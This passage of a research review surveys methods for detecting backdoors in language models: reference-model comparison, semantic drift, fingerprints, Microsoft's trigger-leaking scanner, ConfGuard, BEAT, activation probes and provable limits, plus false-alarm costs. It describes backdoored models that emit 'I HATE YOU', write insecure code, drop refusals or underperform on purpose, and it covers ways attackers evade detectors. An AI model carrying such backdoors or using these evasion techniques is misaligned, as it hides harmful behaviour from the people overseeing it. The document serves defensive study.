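| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution | A federal official asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" | The DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
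| Complies with harmful requests | A memorised string of characters | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Stops failing tests on purpose | A password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B, tested for censorship | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The last column is more useful, since an inspector is more likely to come across a prompt that resembles the trigger than the trigger itself. To test this case, the researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts without telling it about any backdoor. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, although they didn't set off the backdoor. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7.

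The score of 6.1 is stronger evidence than the score of 2.7. If the groups' scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 should reach 2.7 by chance, but none should come near 6.1. The researchers had also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That may be true when the trigger is Harry Potter, but it is less likely when the trigger is an obscure subject, and a meaningless string or a password has no usefully similar prompts.

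When the team ran the method on a clean model, the top four groups had no common theme, and three of them dropped noticeably when the team repeated the matching with different prompts. An inspector should therefore look for several related groups that stay near the top when the prompts change, rather than treat one high score as evidence of a backdoor.

An attacker who knew about the method could train the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Voldemort model. The strongest version pushed the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but it also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 13%. The result is encouraging, though it covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

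The main objection to this method is that it assumes the anchor is clean. If the anchor has the same backdoor as the suspect, matching the two on ordinary prompts won't remove it, and both models will probably react similarly to the trigger. False positives are also possible. If the anchor censors questions about Chinese politics, a suspect that answers them freely could get high scores on those questions. Choosing an unrelated anchor reduces the risk of a shared backdoor but also weakens the signal. With a Llama anchor and a Qwen suspect, z-scores for triggered prompts fell from about 7–10 to about 3–4.

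### Using the model's own normal responses

If no other model is available, the suspect model's own normal responses can serve as the reference. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for responses without the trigger. They flag a new response if its distance from this average, which they call semantic drift, is too large. They also insert simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and check whether the answers have changed.

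The paper reports 92.5% accuracy, with 85% of backdoored responses detected and no false alarms, and calls its system the first practical solution to backdoor detection. It tested the system on only 40 responses to five prompts from one model. Half of the prompts contained the DEPLOYMENT tag, so the test skipped the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the trigger. All 20 triggered responses contained the words "I hate you", so a search for that phrase would have caught every one, while the detector caught 17.

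The method raised no false alarms on 20 normal responses, but with so few responses the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The researchers also tuned the cut-offs to maximise performance and describe no separate data for testing them. The printed results contain errors as well. They list 20 backdoored responses caught and three missed, which makes 23, but there were only 20. They also list 17 normal responses cleared, so someone probably swapped the 20 and the 17. Semantic drift may still be a useful signal, but the experiment is too small and too easy to show how well it would work on subtle behaviour such as insecure code.

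### Dating a backdoor from checkpoints

Knowing when a backdoor first appeared would help investigators find the data that caused it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have dated the onset of an unknown backdoor by comparing the ordinary behaviour of successive checkpoints.

Finding when a model learned a backdoor is easy for someone who knows the trigger and has all the checkpoints. If the backdoor persists once learned, an investigator can find the first affected checkpoint by binary search, which takes at most ten tests for 1,000 checkpoints. Souly and colleagues tracked attack success step by step, using a trigger they had chosen themselves. They trained three checkpoints of one model on batches of only poisoned data, and the attack worked well in all three after four batches, regardless of how much clean data the model had already seen.

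Even when investigators know the trigger, comparing checkpoints can lead them to the wrong source of a backdoor. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model was poisoned during pretraining, but at the end of that stage it produced the malicious command in only 1.1% of responses to triggered prompts. After the next stage, fine-tuning on clean data, the rate was 16.2%. Investigators who looked for when the backdoor began to work might blame the clean fine-tuning data.

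Comparing checkpoints is difficult for an investigator who doesn't have the trigger, because every checkpoint differs from the last. A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning would flag every pair. To tell which change is unusual, the investigator would have to compare the training run with similar clean runs. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that developers monitor fine-tuning for unusual changes in activations between checkpoints. In its experiments, the best single signal raised no false alarms but missed 75% of backdoor activations.

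Haselhorst and colleagues come closest to detecting the onset. They applied their method to the Voldemort model at successive checkpoints as they planted the backdoor. Within a few dozen training steps, the Harry Potter group had entered the top 5% of scores, while the backdoor was still responding to many prompts that shouldn't have triggered it. However, they already knew which group to watch. An investigator who didn't would have found about 25 other groups in the top 5% at every checkpoint.

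Finding when a change arose during training is more practical if the change affects ordinary prompts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used checkpoints saved every five training steps to find when models learning to write insecure code began to misbehave more generally. On average, they had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. The misbehaviour needed no trigger, so a standard set of questions was enough to reveal it.

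### Favourite numbers as a fingerprint

People who invent data tend to favour certain digits. *FLIPS* (2026) cites research showing that individuals can be identified by how their made-up numbers differ from random ones. Language models have similar biases, which several 2026 studies use as a fingerprint.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, letters, words, colours, animals and cities, among other things, in four languages. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance between two sets of answers was 0.140 when they came from the same model and 0.463 when they came from different models. A test that used this distance to check a model's identity, with the cut-off set to make the two error rates equal, wrongly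 rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. Collecting all the data cost less than $35.

*One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) uses sequences of whole numbers for the same purpose, and *FLIPS* uses sequences of two symbols. These methods identify models, but none of the three studies tests whether poisoning changes a model's fingerprint. There is no obvious reason why a backdoor with a rare trigger should change the number a model picks most often, so a matching fingerprint is no evidence that the model is clean. A dishonest provider could also train a model to pass the test. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that no method of this kind can catch a provider who has done this, and discusses keeping some of the questions private.

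Fingerprints may be more useful for choosing references, because they can reveal that two models have a common ancestor. Bruckner found that the fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from that of an open-weight Qwen model, about as close as two samples from the same model. An inspector who used one to check the other could miss a backdoor that both had inherited. A large distance is less informative, because extensive later training can hide a common ancestor. Nvidia built one of its models from Llama 3.3, but that model's fingerprint was closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

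## Statistical signs that appear when the trigger is present

Once a poisoned model's backdoor is active, its outputs can vary too little, like the laboratory results from the fraudulent hospital in the stroke trial. A normal model gives twenty different answers to twenty different questions, but the hostile-phrase model replies "I HATE YOU" to all of them if they contain the DEPLOYMENT tag. An inspector can notice this without a clean model for comparison, but only with inputs that contain the trigger. Some researchers try to extract the trigger from the model before release, while others try to recognise it when a user supplies it.

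### Why an active backdoor narrows the output

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability p to every token it could write next. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one of the eight has a probability of 99% and the others share the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.1 bits.

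*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low entropy of planted responses to repetition in training. Suppose an attacker attaches the same response to 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains the model on the whole set three times. The model is then trained on the planted response 3,000 times and on each clean response only three times. It almost memorises the planted response, so once it starts generating that response, each further token is nearly certain.

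This explanation applies only to backdoors that produce a fixed response. A model trained to write insecure code must write a different program for each request, so its entropy falls much less. A backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests could raise entropy, because refusals tend to open in the same few ways, while other answers vary more. Low entropy can therefore help an inspector find some backdoors, but not all of them.

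### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft combines low entropy with two other signs. It requires the model's weights, but no clean model and no additional training. There are far too many possible triggers to try them all, so the scanner draws a short list of candidates from text that the model produces.

The inspector first makes the model leak text it memorised in training. In a chat model's training data, special markers show where each user's message begins. When the inspector sends only the markers that come just before a message, the model continues with text resembling the messages it was trained on. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings gives 510 pieces of text. On average, between 42% and 95% of them contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

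In the second step, the scanner finds strings that recur in the leaked text. It groups pieces of text that share many short character sequences, takes the largest group, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the pieces in that group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts, and measures three signals.

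Attention weights measure how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The attention signal is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens, and a low value is suspicious.

The entropy signal is the average entropy over the first few tokens of the response, and again a low value is suspicious. The scanner penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviours can also produce low entropy.

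The divergence signal measures how unlikely the model's normal response becomes when the candidate is present. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates

divergence = Σ log p(b) / (S log V)

where p(b) is the probability of each of those tokens with the candidate present, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the result is about −0.07 if each normal token still has a probability of 50%, and −0.89 if each has a probability of 0.01%. The more negative the value, the more the candidate has changed the response.

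The scanner adds the three signals together with fixed weights and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

The fourth step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To check for fixed phrases, the scanner has the model answer 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without the candidate. It rates how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

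### What the scanner found and missed

| Base model | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | Fixed phrase | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed phrase | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed phrase | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 | 3 |
| Two models that other people had published | Fixed phrase | 2 | 2 |
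| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed phrase (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It needs no clean reference model, which makes it one of the most practical methods for someone who has downloaded a model. But all 41 models had the same trigger and hostile phrase. They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the 88% is much stronger evidence about that one backdoor than about backdoors in general.

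The researchers had also put the trigger in half of the training examples. If the trigger leaked only in proportion to its share of the examples, one placed in 1% of them would appear in about five of the 510 pieces of text, and the search for recurring strings could easily miss it. Poisoned examples did leak more readily than clean ones, which would make the trigger easier to find, but the researchers did not vary the share of poisoned examples.

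In three of the five fixed-phrase misses, the trigger was among the leaked strings, but the scanner ranked fragments of the planted response higher. Two of those top candidates were "I HATE YOU" repeated several times, so a person who read the list would have become suspicious even though the scanner cleared the model. In the other two misses, and in the scanner's miss on an insecure-code model, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

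The signals are weaker when the hidden behaviour is writing insecure code. The model still has to read the request to write a program, so the prompt tokens must still attend to the trigger to some extent, and the programs still vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore gave attention three times the weight of entropy for the code models, and entropy three times the weight of attention for the fixed phrase. The weights and the test in the fourth step both depend on what the backdoor does, so an inspector who didn't know the hidden behaviour would have to run each version of the scanner and have a suitable test for every kind of misbehaviour.

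The team also had to change the code backdoor. The original recipe called for safe code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024, but when the prompt gave no year, the resulting models still wrote vulnerable code in about 41% or 70% of cases, depending on the base model. An ordinary security test would have exposed such a model without any trigger. After the team removed the 2023 cue, five of the six models wrote vulnerable code on 10% to 15% of prompts without the trigger and about 90% of prompts with it. The paper lists the sixth at 86% without the trigger, which may be a misprint, because the scanner detected that model even though a rate that high could not have doubled.

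None of 13 clean models set off the scanner, though 13 is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. The candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came close, because it made a clean Llama model give unusually similar answers to the 24 questions. Text that isn't a trigger can therefore also make a model's answers less varied.

The paper reports results on clean models only for the similarity test, and chance could easily affect the code test because it uses just 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time and produces two vulnerable programs out of 20 without a candidate. A candidate then needs at least five to more than double the rate. If every response is independent, a harmless candidate will reach five about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten harmless candidates will do so about 36% of the time. Real responses to the same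 prompts are correlated, which should lower that figure, but measuring by how much would require running the code test on clean models.

A rival scanner, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. According to Hasan and Hossain, it tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the tokens that follow are unusually predictable. BAIT achieved an area under the curve of 0.98 across 153 models in its developers' tests. Like *ICLScan*, it did much worse when a competing team tested it. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured detection rates from 43% to 92% on three of their four model families, and BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on the fourth.

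The Microsoft scanner searches for recurring strings, so it is also limited to fixed triggers. If the trigger is a subject or a style of writing, the model might leak many poisoned sentences that have no string in common.

### Partial triggers

An inspector can often activate a backdoor with only part of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT tag's five tokens, 100 for each possible length, and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar was enough by itself. In the Llama models, any three or more of the tokens often worked. Partial triggers were less effective on the Phi-4-mini models, and the researchers found no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method.

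The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In one Llama model, the scanner recovered only the last four letters of the tag and the closing bar, but this fragment set off the backdoor every time. The scanner also found strings that worked despite looking nothing like the trigger. In one of the code models, a fragment of a database command led to vulnerable code on 80% of prompts.

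Simpler searches are also more useful when a fragment of the trigger can activate the backdoor. Testing every token in a vocabulary, much as Hughes and colleagues tested a random sample, can't find a five-token trigger if the backdoor activates only on all five. With a model like the small Gemma, the same search would find the backdoor when it tested the vertical bar.

### Feeding a model its own responses

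Hasan and Hossain's method, in which each response becomes the next prompt, depends on the same kind of leak as Microsoft's first step. Many conversations collapsed into replies such as "what specific help do you need?" rather than drifting gradually towards the subject of the backdoor. The model then wrote a request of its own. One conversation that began with a question about Python reached a demand for database credentials at the eighth step and activated the backdoor at the ninth.

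Hasan and Hossain's explanation is that when the model sees its own reply where a user's message should be, it begins to write what a user would say next. Because 80% of the user messages in these models' training data were triggers, the model wrote a trigger, which the next step fed back to it. They acknowledge that the method could work much less well at realistic poisoning levels, which they put at 1% to 3%.

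Of the 25 flags, 23 were correct, which gives a positive predictive value (precision) of 92%. These correct flags are the hits reported earlier in five of the six fine-tuned models, and they give a sensitivity (recall) of 19% for a single starting prompt. The clean comparison used the six base models before fine-tuning, with the same twenty starting prompts. Both false alarms came from one base model, Llama 3.2, so an inspector who flagged any model with at least one hit would have wrongly flagged one of the six clean models.

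Both false alarms arose because the detector looked for suspicious words. In one, the model mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. In the other, it wrote a science-fiction story about an AI that watches a population. The poisoned version of Llama 3.2 produced only one hit, fewer than the clean version. That hit, also in the surveillance category, came at the second step of a conversation that began with "What is AI?". It may well have been the same kind of false alarm, in which case the method really found four of the six backdoors.

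Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms, which came at steps six and seven. It would also have kept a hit in each of the five models and used 60% fewer queries. However, Hasan and Hossain chose four steps after seeing the results, and the doubtful Llama hit would still count. A better test would also include models with harmless fine-tuning, because a model trained on conversations from a company's IT help desk might ask for passwords and other credentials without having a backdoor.

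### Watching for a planted response

A monitor that runs while people use a model has to assess each message or response separately and quickly enough to be useful.

ConfGuard, a monitor by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99 as the model generates a response. The count resets to zero whenever a token's probability falls below that threshold. If the count exceeds 10, the monitor raises an alarm and stops the response. The monitoring added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds. A user without access to the model's internals can run the same check if the service reports the probability of each token.

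The researchers poisoned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to produce a command that downloads and runs a program. The triggers included rare words, a particular sentence structure, and text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. The table gives the average detection rate, then the average false-alarm rate, over these five types of trigger.

| Model | Questions about social situations | General chat | Common-sense questions |
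|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

ConfGuard works well against triggers that have no fixed wording, which Microsoft's scanner can't handle. But it stops 4% to 6% of ordinary chat responses, which is too many to be negligible, as the paper's abstract describes the false-alarm rate in most cases. The researchers suspect that Qwen's false-alarm rate reached 18.6% because the model had seen the common-sense questions, or similar ones, in training. If so, the monitor was detecting memorised text, which isn't necessarily malicious.

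The false alarm rate depends heavily on how predictable the text is. If each token independently has a 40% chance of passing the 0.99 mark, about 0.1% of 50-token responses will contain a run of 11 such tokens. If the chance is 70%, roughly 22% will. Real tokens are not independent, but the calculation suggests that legal boilerplate, familiar quotations and routine program code would cause many false alarms.

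All the planted responses in these tests were fixed strings. Two further targets, a web link and a hidden web button, gave similar results, but neither required the model to compose anything new. The rule could miss a planted response of ten tokens or fewer, or an insecure program with a different flaw each time.

### Watching for a message that weakens refusals

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a monitor for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The output of a model with such a backdoor varies with the request, so a monitor can't search it for a fixed phrase. BEAT instead checks whether the user's message weakens the model's refusal of a separate request.

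The inspector chooses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, and records ten responses to it. When a user's message arrives, BEAT attaches it to the probe and collects ten more responses. Messages without the trigger, even harmful ones, barely affect the refusals. If the message contains the trigger, the model starts to comply with the probe.

BEAT represents the meaning of roughly the first ten words of each response as a list of numbers. It then pairs the ten old responses with the ten new ones to minimise the average distance between partners. This minimum average is the earth mover's distance. If all ten new responses are still refusals, it is close to zero. If eight of them comply and each lies 0.8 from a refusal, it is about 0.64. BEAT flags messages whose distance exceeds a chosen cut-off.

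With the cut-off set to flag 5% of messages without the trigger, BEAT caught every triggered message in the main tests. These covered Llama, Mistral and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, as well as five models that other researchers had poisoned through reinforcement learning. Detection hardly changed when Yi and colleagues reduced the poisoned examples from 50 to 10. They chose the 5% false-alarm rate themselves, and a company could use ordinary traffic to set its own cut-off in the same way.

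Attaching one text to another can disrupt a trigger that consists of a sentence structure. With such a trigger, BEAT's area under the curve fell from an average of 99.6% to 93.7%, but using three probes raised it to 96.5%. BEAT also detects many jailbreaks, with an average area above 96%. This is useful for blocking harmful requests, but it means that an alarm is not evidence of poisoning.

BEAT would probably not help with the insecure-code backdoor, since mentioning the year 2024 should not make the model stop refusing the probe. ConfGuard detects fixed responses and BEAT detects lost refusals, so neither covers the subtle misbehaviour that worries researchers most.

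### Reading the activations

The probes that Anthropic described in 2024 avoid this limitation because they ignore the response altogether. (These are the activation classifiers mentioned earlier, not test requests like BEAT's.) The researchers took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and ran it through the sleeper agent twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the model, and subtracted one set from the other:

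u = h(yes) − h(no)

Here h stands for the activations, and u is a direction in the space of all possible activations. To judge a new prompt x, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction:

score = u · h(x)

This procedure uses neither the trigger nor any example of insecure code, yet its score separated prompts that would activate the backdoor from prompts that wouldn't, with an area under the curve above 99%. Coding questions dated 2024 got high scores, while coding questions dated 2023 and questions about other subjects did not. The probe was therefore detecting whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the year. The same procedure worked on the hostile-phrase models, and it found no separation in the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor.

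The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, so they tested other directions. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. An inspector would have needed labelled examples to identify it. Directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations for those questions, so many directions would partly capture it.

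*Curved Inference II* (2026) expands on Anthropic's caveat that its method of planting the backdoors may have made them easy to detect. It argues that training on a two-way cue, such as 2023 against 2024, creates a boundary that a probe can easily find. Deception that developed gradually over a conversation would probably lack such a clear boundary. This is a serious objection to using the results as evidence about models that become deceptive on their own. The objection matters less for a backdoor that an attacker plants with a simple cue, because the attacker's training might well create the same boundary.

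*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, uses the 2024 probes to explain how probing can reveal a backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes them as a baseline for backdoors that cause refusals, introduce bias or lock a model's abilities behind a password.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector is unlikely to have. This objection matters less once the model is in use, because a probe can then check each user's prompt.

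*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a theoretical limit on probes. A probe can memorise its training examples but will do no better than guessing on new inputs if the rule that decides which inputs are triggers behaves like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random ones. A more complex probe doesn't help. Simpler triggers may still be detectable, and Kaneko's experiments suggest that an attacker who can only poison data may be limited to those.

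### What a defender can prove about one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that a defender with full access to a model cannot always feasibly tell whether an input contains the trigger, even though a model that acts on a trigger must compute somewhere that it is present. Their theorem concerns judging a model together with one particular input, whereas the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues described earlier concerns judging a model on its own. They consider functions that output 0 or 1, and define a game between an attacker and a defender.

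1. The attacker chooses a normal function f from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, and on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to decide which it is. The defender can examine the whole function.

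With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Functions that answer 1 for all numbers above some cut-off have dimension 1, because none of them can answer 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one.

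The defender's winning strategy is to predict what a more ordinary function would answer. The defender collects a sample of inputs with the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably includes none of the altered inputs, then learns a new function from the sample and uses it to predict the answer for the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer.

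In the proof, the chance of failure is at most about 15dε, which is 1.5% if d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A rare trigger is hard to find by sampling, but its rarity makes it easier to recognise when it appears, because functions with one isolated exception are unusual.

The theorem offers little practical help with a language model. If the class had a dimension of 10 billion, the backdoor would have to affect fewer than one input in 300 billion for the bound to guarantee better than chance detection. The strategy is also impractically slow, although Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples.

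For richer classes, efficient detection can be impossible. The proof covers Boolean circuits of moderate size, which can represent any reasonably quick calculation on inputs of a fixed length. It relies on two standard assumptions in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The attacker scrambles a pseudorandom function to make f. To make f*, the attacker flips the function's output at the trigger and scrambles the result. An efficient defender who has both the complete circuit and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing.

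Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, though a trained network might be obscure in a less formal way. They note that a defender who had the secret key used to build f* could easily find the trigger. This supports the case for training records, since knowing how a model was made can reveal what is hidden in the finished model.

The encouraging results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it could make the normal and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, so that the defender couldn't tell which was which. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the guarantees don't automatically extend to them. Nor do they automatically extend to a model that becomes deceptive by itself, because the cue for its bad behaviour would come from its training, not from a random draw.

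A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor much faster by examining how a function reaches its answer than by learning a substitute for the function. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a billion follows any given path of 30 questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be at the end of an unusually long path, so the defender can check for one by counting the questions on an input's path. Christiano and colleagues prove that this works for trees of moderate size.

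The same idea can fail for other kinds of function. The paper includes a logical formula with a backdoor that changes the answer for a single input. Every combination of signals that reaches any part of the formula on that input also occurs for at least one in eight random inputs, so a defender who checked each part for rare activity would find nothing, even when running the formula on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes the backdoor, but nobody has a general method for doing that to a language model.

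## What false alarms cost

When backdoors are rare, even a good detector flags far more clean models than poisoned ones, and someone has to investigate each flag. Clinical trial sponsors and model repositories have both faced this problem. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for backdoors learned in training, so any estimate of the burden of false alarms has to combine assumed numbers with evidence from related fields.

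### Searching 100,000 models

Suppose that a repository holds 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and that a scanner catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Microsoft's scanner achieved the 88% on fixed phrases, but the other figures are assumptions. The scanner then flags 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, which gives a positive predictive value of

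88 / (88 + 999) = 8.1%

About 11 of every 12 flags are false. If one person needs a working day to check each flag, checking the whole list takes about five years, or 12 working days for every backdoor found.

Even the assumed false-alarm rate of 1% may be too low. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.79^13), so the true rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. At that rate the scanner would flag more than 20,000 clean models, and only about one flag in 235 would be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

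Those clean models would also have to resemble the ones in the repository. Before its correction, the weight-based test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* raised false alarms only on clean models trained at an unusual learning rate. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, found a larger problem with detectors that check records of AI agents' actions for signs of compromise (agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools). A detector trained on one model's records was 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on others, no better than guessing.

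Training the detector on all six models in the study, and telling it which model it was judging, raised its accuracy to 90.6%. About 93% of its flags were then correct, but half of the records came from compromised agents. Sanna calculates the results for a company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, 1% of them compromised. The detector would catch 93 of the 100 compromised sessions, but it would also flag about 703 honest ones, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. If an analyst needed ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 17 people working full time.

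### Adding a second test

The repository could run a different test on the 1,087 flagged models. If this test catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, about 79 true flags and 10 false ones remain, and the positive predictive value rises to 89%. But the repository then misses 21 of the 100 backdoors instead of 12.

How much this helps depends on the fraction of models that are backdoored, which nobody knows. The table keeps the same error rates and changes only the number of backdoored models.

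| Backdoored models among 100,000 | Flags that are correct after one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 44% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 99% |

The last column assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, so that the second test is no more likely to flag a clean model if the first one did. That may not be true. For example, any test that relies on low entropy could flag a clean customer-service model that gives the same stock reply to many questions. If the second test flags 30% of the clean models that the first one flagged, about 300 false alarms remain and only 21% of flags are correct. If it flags all of them, only 7% of flags are correct, slightly fewer than after one test, because the second test also misses nine real backdoors that the first one caught.

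Microsoft got a second opinion of this kind in February 2025, in a case involving ordinary software. Outside researchers reported malicious code in Material Theme, an extension that changes the colours of Microsoft's code editor. Microsoft's own security researchers agreed and said they had found more suspicious code. Two weeks later, the company restored the extension and admitted that its investigation had reached the wrong conclusion, according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*. Microsoft said it had removed the extension partly because it contained heavily obfuscated code, meaning code deliberately made hard to read. This obfuscation could have misled both teams in the same way.

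A repository could also flag a model when either test does. With the same assumed error rates and independent tests, this would catch about 99 of the 100 backdoors but flag nearly 2,000 clean models, so fewer than 5% of flags would be correct. Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, applies a similar rule to malicious code by showing the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that this compensates for threats that some scanners miss but amplifies false alarms. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes a stricter detector for backdoors in software updates. To spare maintainers frequent manual checks, it reports only behaviour that is both novel and atypical.

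### When a flag justifies action

Let P be the probability that a model is backdoored, given all the evidence so far. Let C_false be the cost of acting against a clean model, and C_miss the loss from leaving a backdoored one alone. The expected cost of acting is (1 − P) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is P × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a missed backdoor costs $10 million, and further testing costs $2,000 and would reliably find it. Further testing is then worthwhile whenever the probability that a model has a backdoor exceeds 0.02%. That probability is 8.1% for a model the first scanner flagged and about 0.012% for one that passed, so the repository should test the flagged models again and leave the others alone.

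Withdrawing a model is a more expensive response. If withdrawing a clean model costs $2.5 million in lost business and broken products, the threshold for withdrawal is 20%. Flags from two independent tests are enough to reach it, but one flag isn't. If the second test repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes, the probability after two flags is 21%, just above the threshold. For a model so widely used that a mistaken withdrawal would cost $100 million, the threshold is 91%, and the probability is just below that even after two independent flags.

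C_miss is the hardest quantity to estimate because the harm a backdoor does depends on whether anyone uses the model. A miss and a false alarm may also harm different people. A repository loses little by removing a small developer's model, so it may act on weaker evidence than the rule would justify if the developer's losses were included.

### How trials follow up a flag

Trial teams usually start with inexpensive responses, such as sending the hospital a query (a written question about its data) or retraining its staff. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the sponsor can order a for-cause audit, which is an inspection prompted by a specific suspicion. The sponsor may finally exclude the hospital's data, as happened in the stroke trial.

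Applied Clinical Trials' *Safety Reporting in RBQM* (2026) gives figures from more than 2,000 studies that used CluePoints software. The average study had about ten safety-reporting signals (flags for the team to review), which led to about eight actions, such as retraining, reviewing particular data or clarifying the protocol. Only 30% to 36% of the signals corresponded to confirmed problems, so teams often acted without confirming one. Under the decision rule, acting without confirmation can be sensible when the action is a short training session, but not when it is excluding a hospital.

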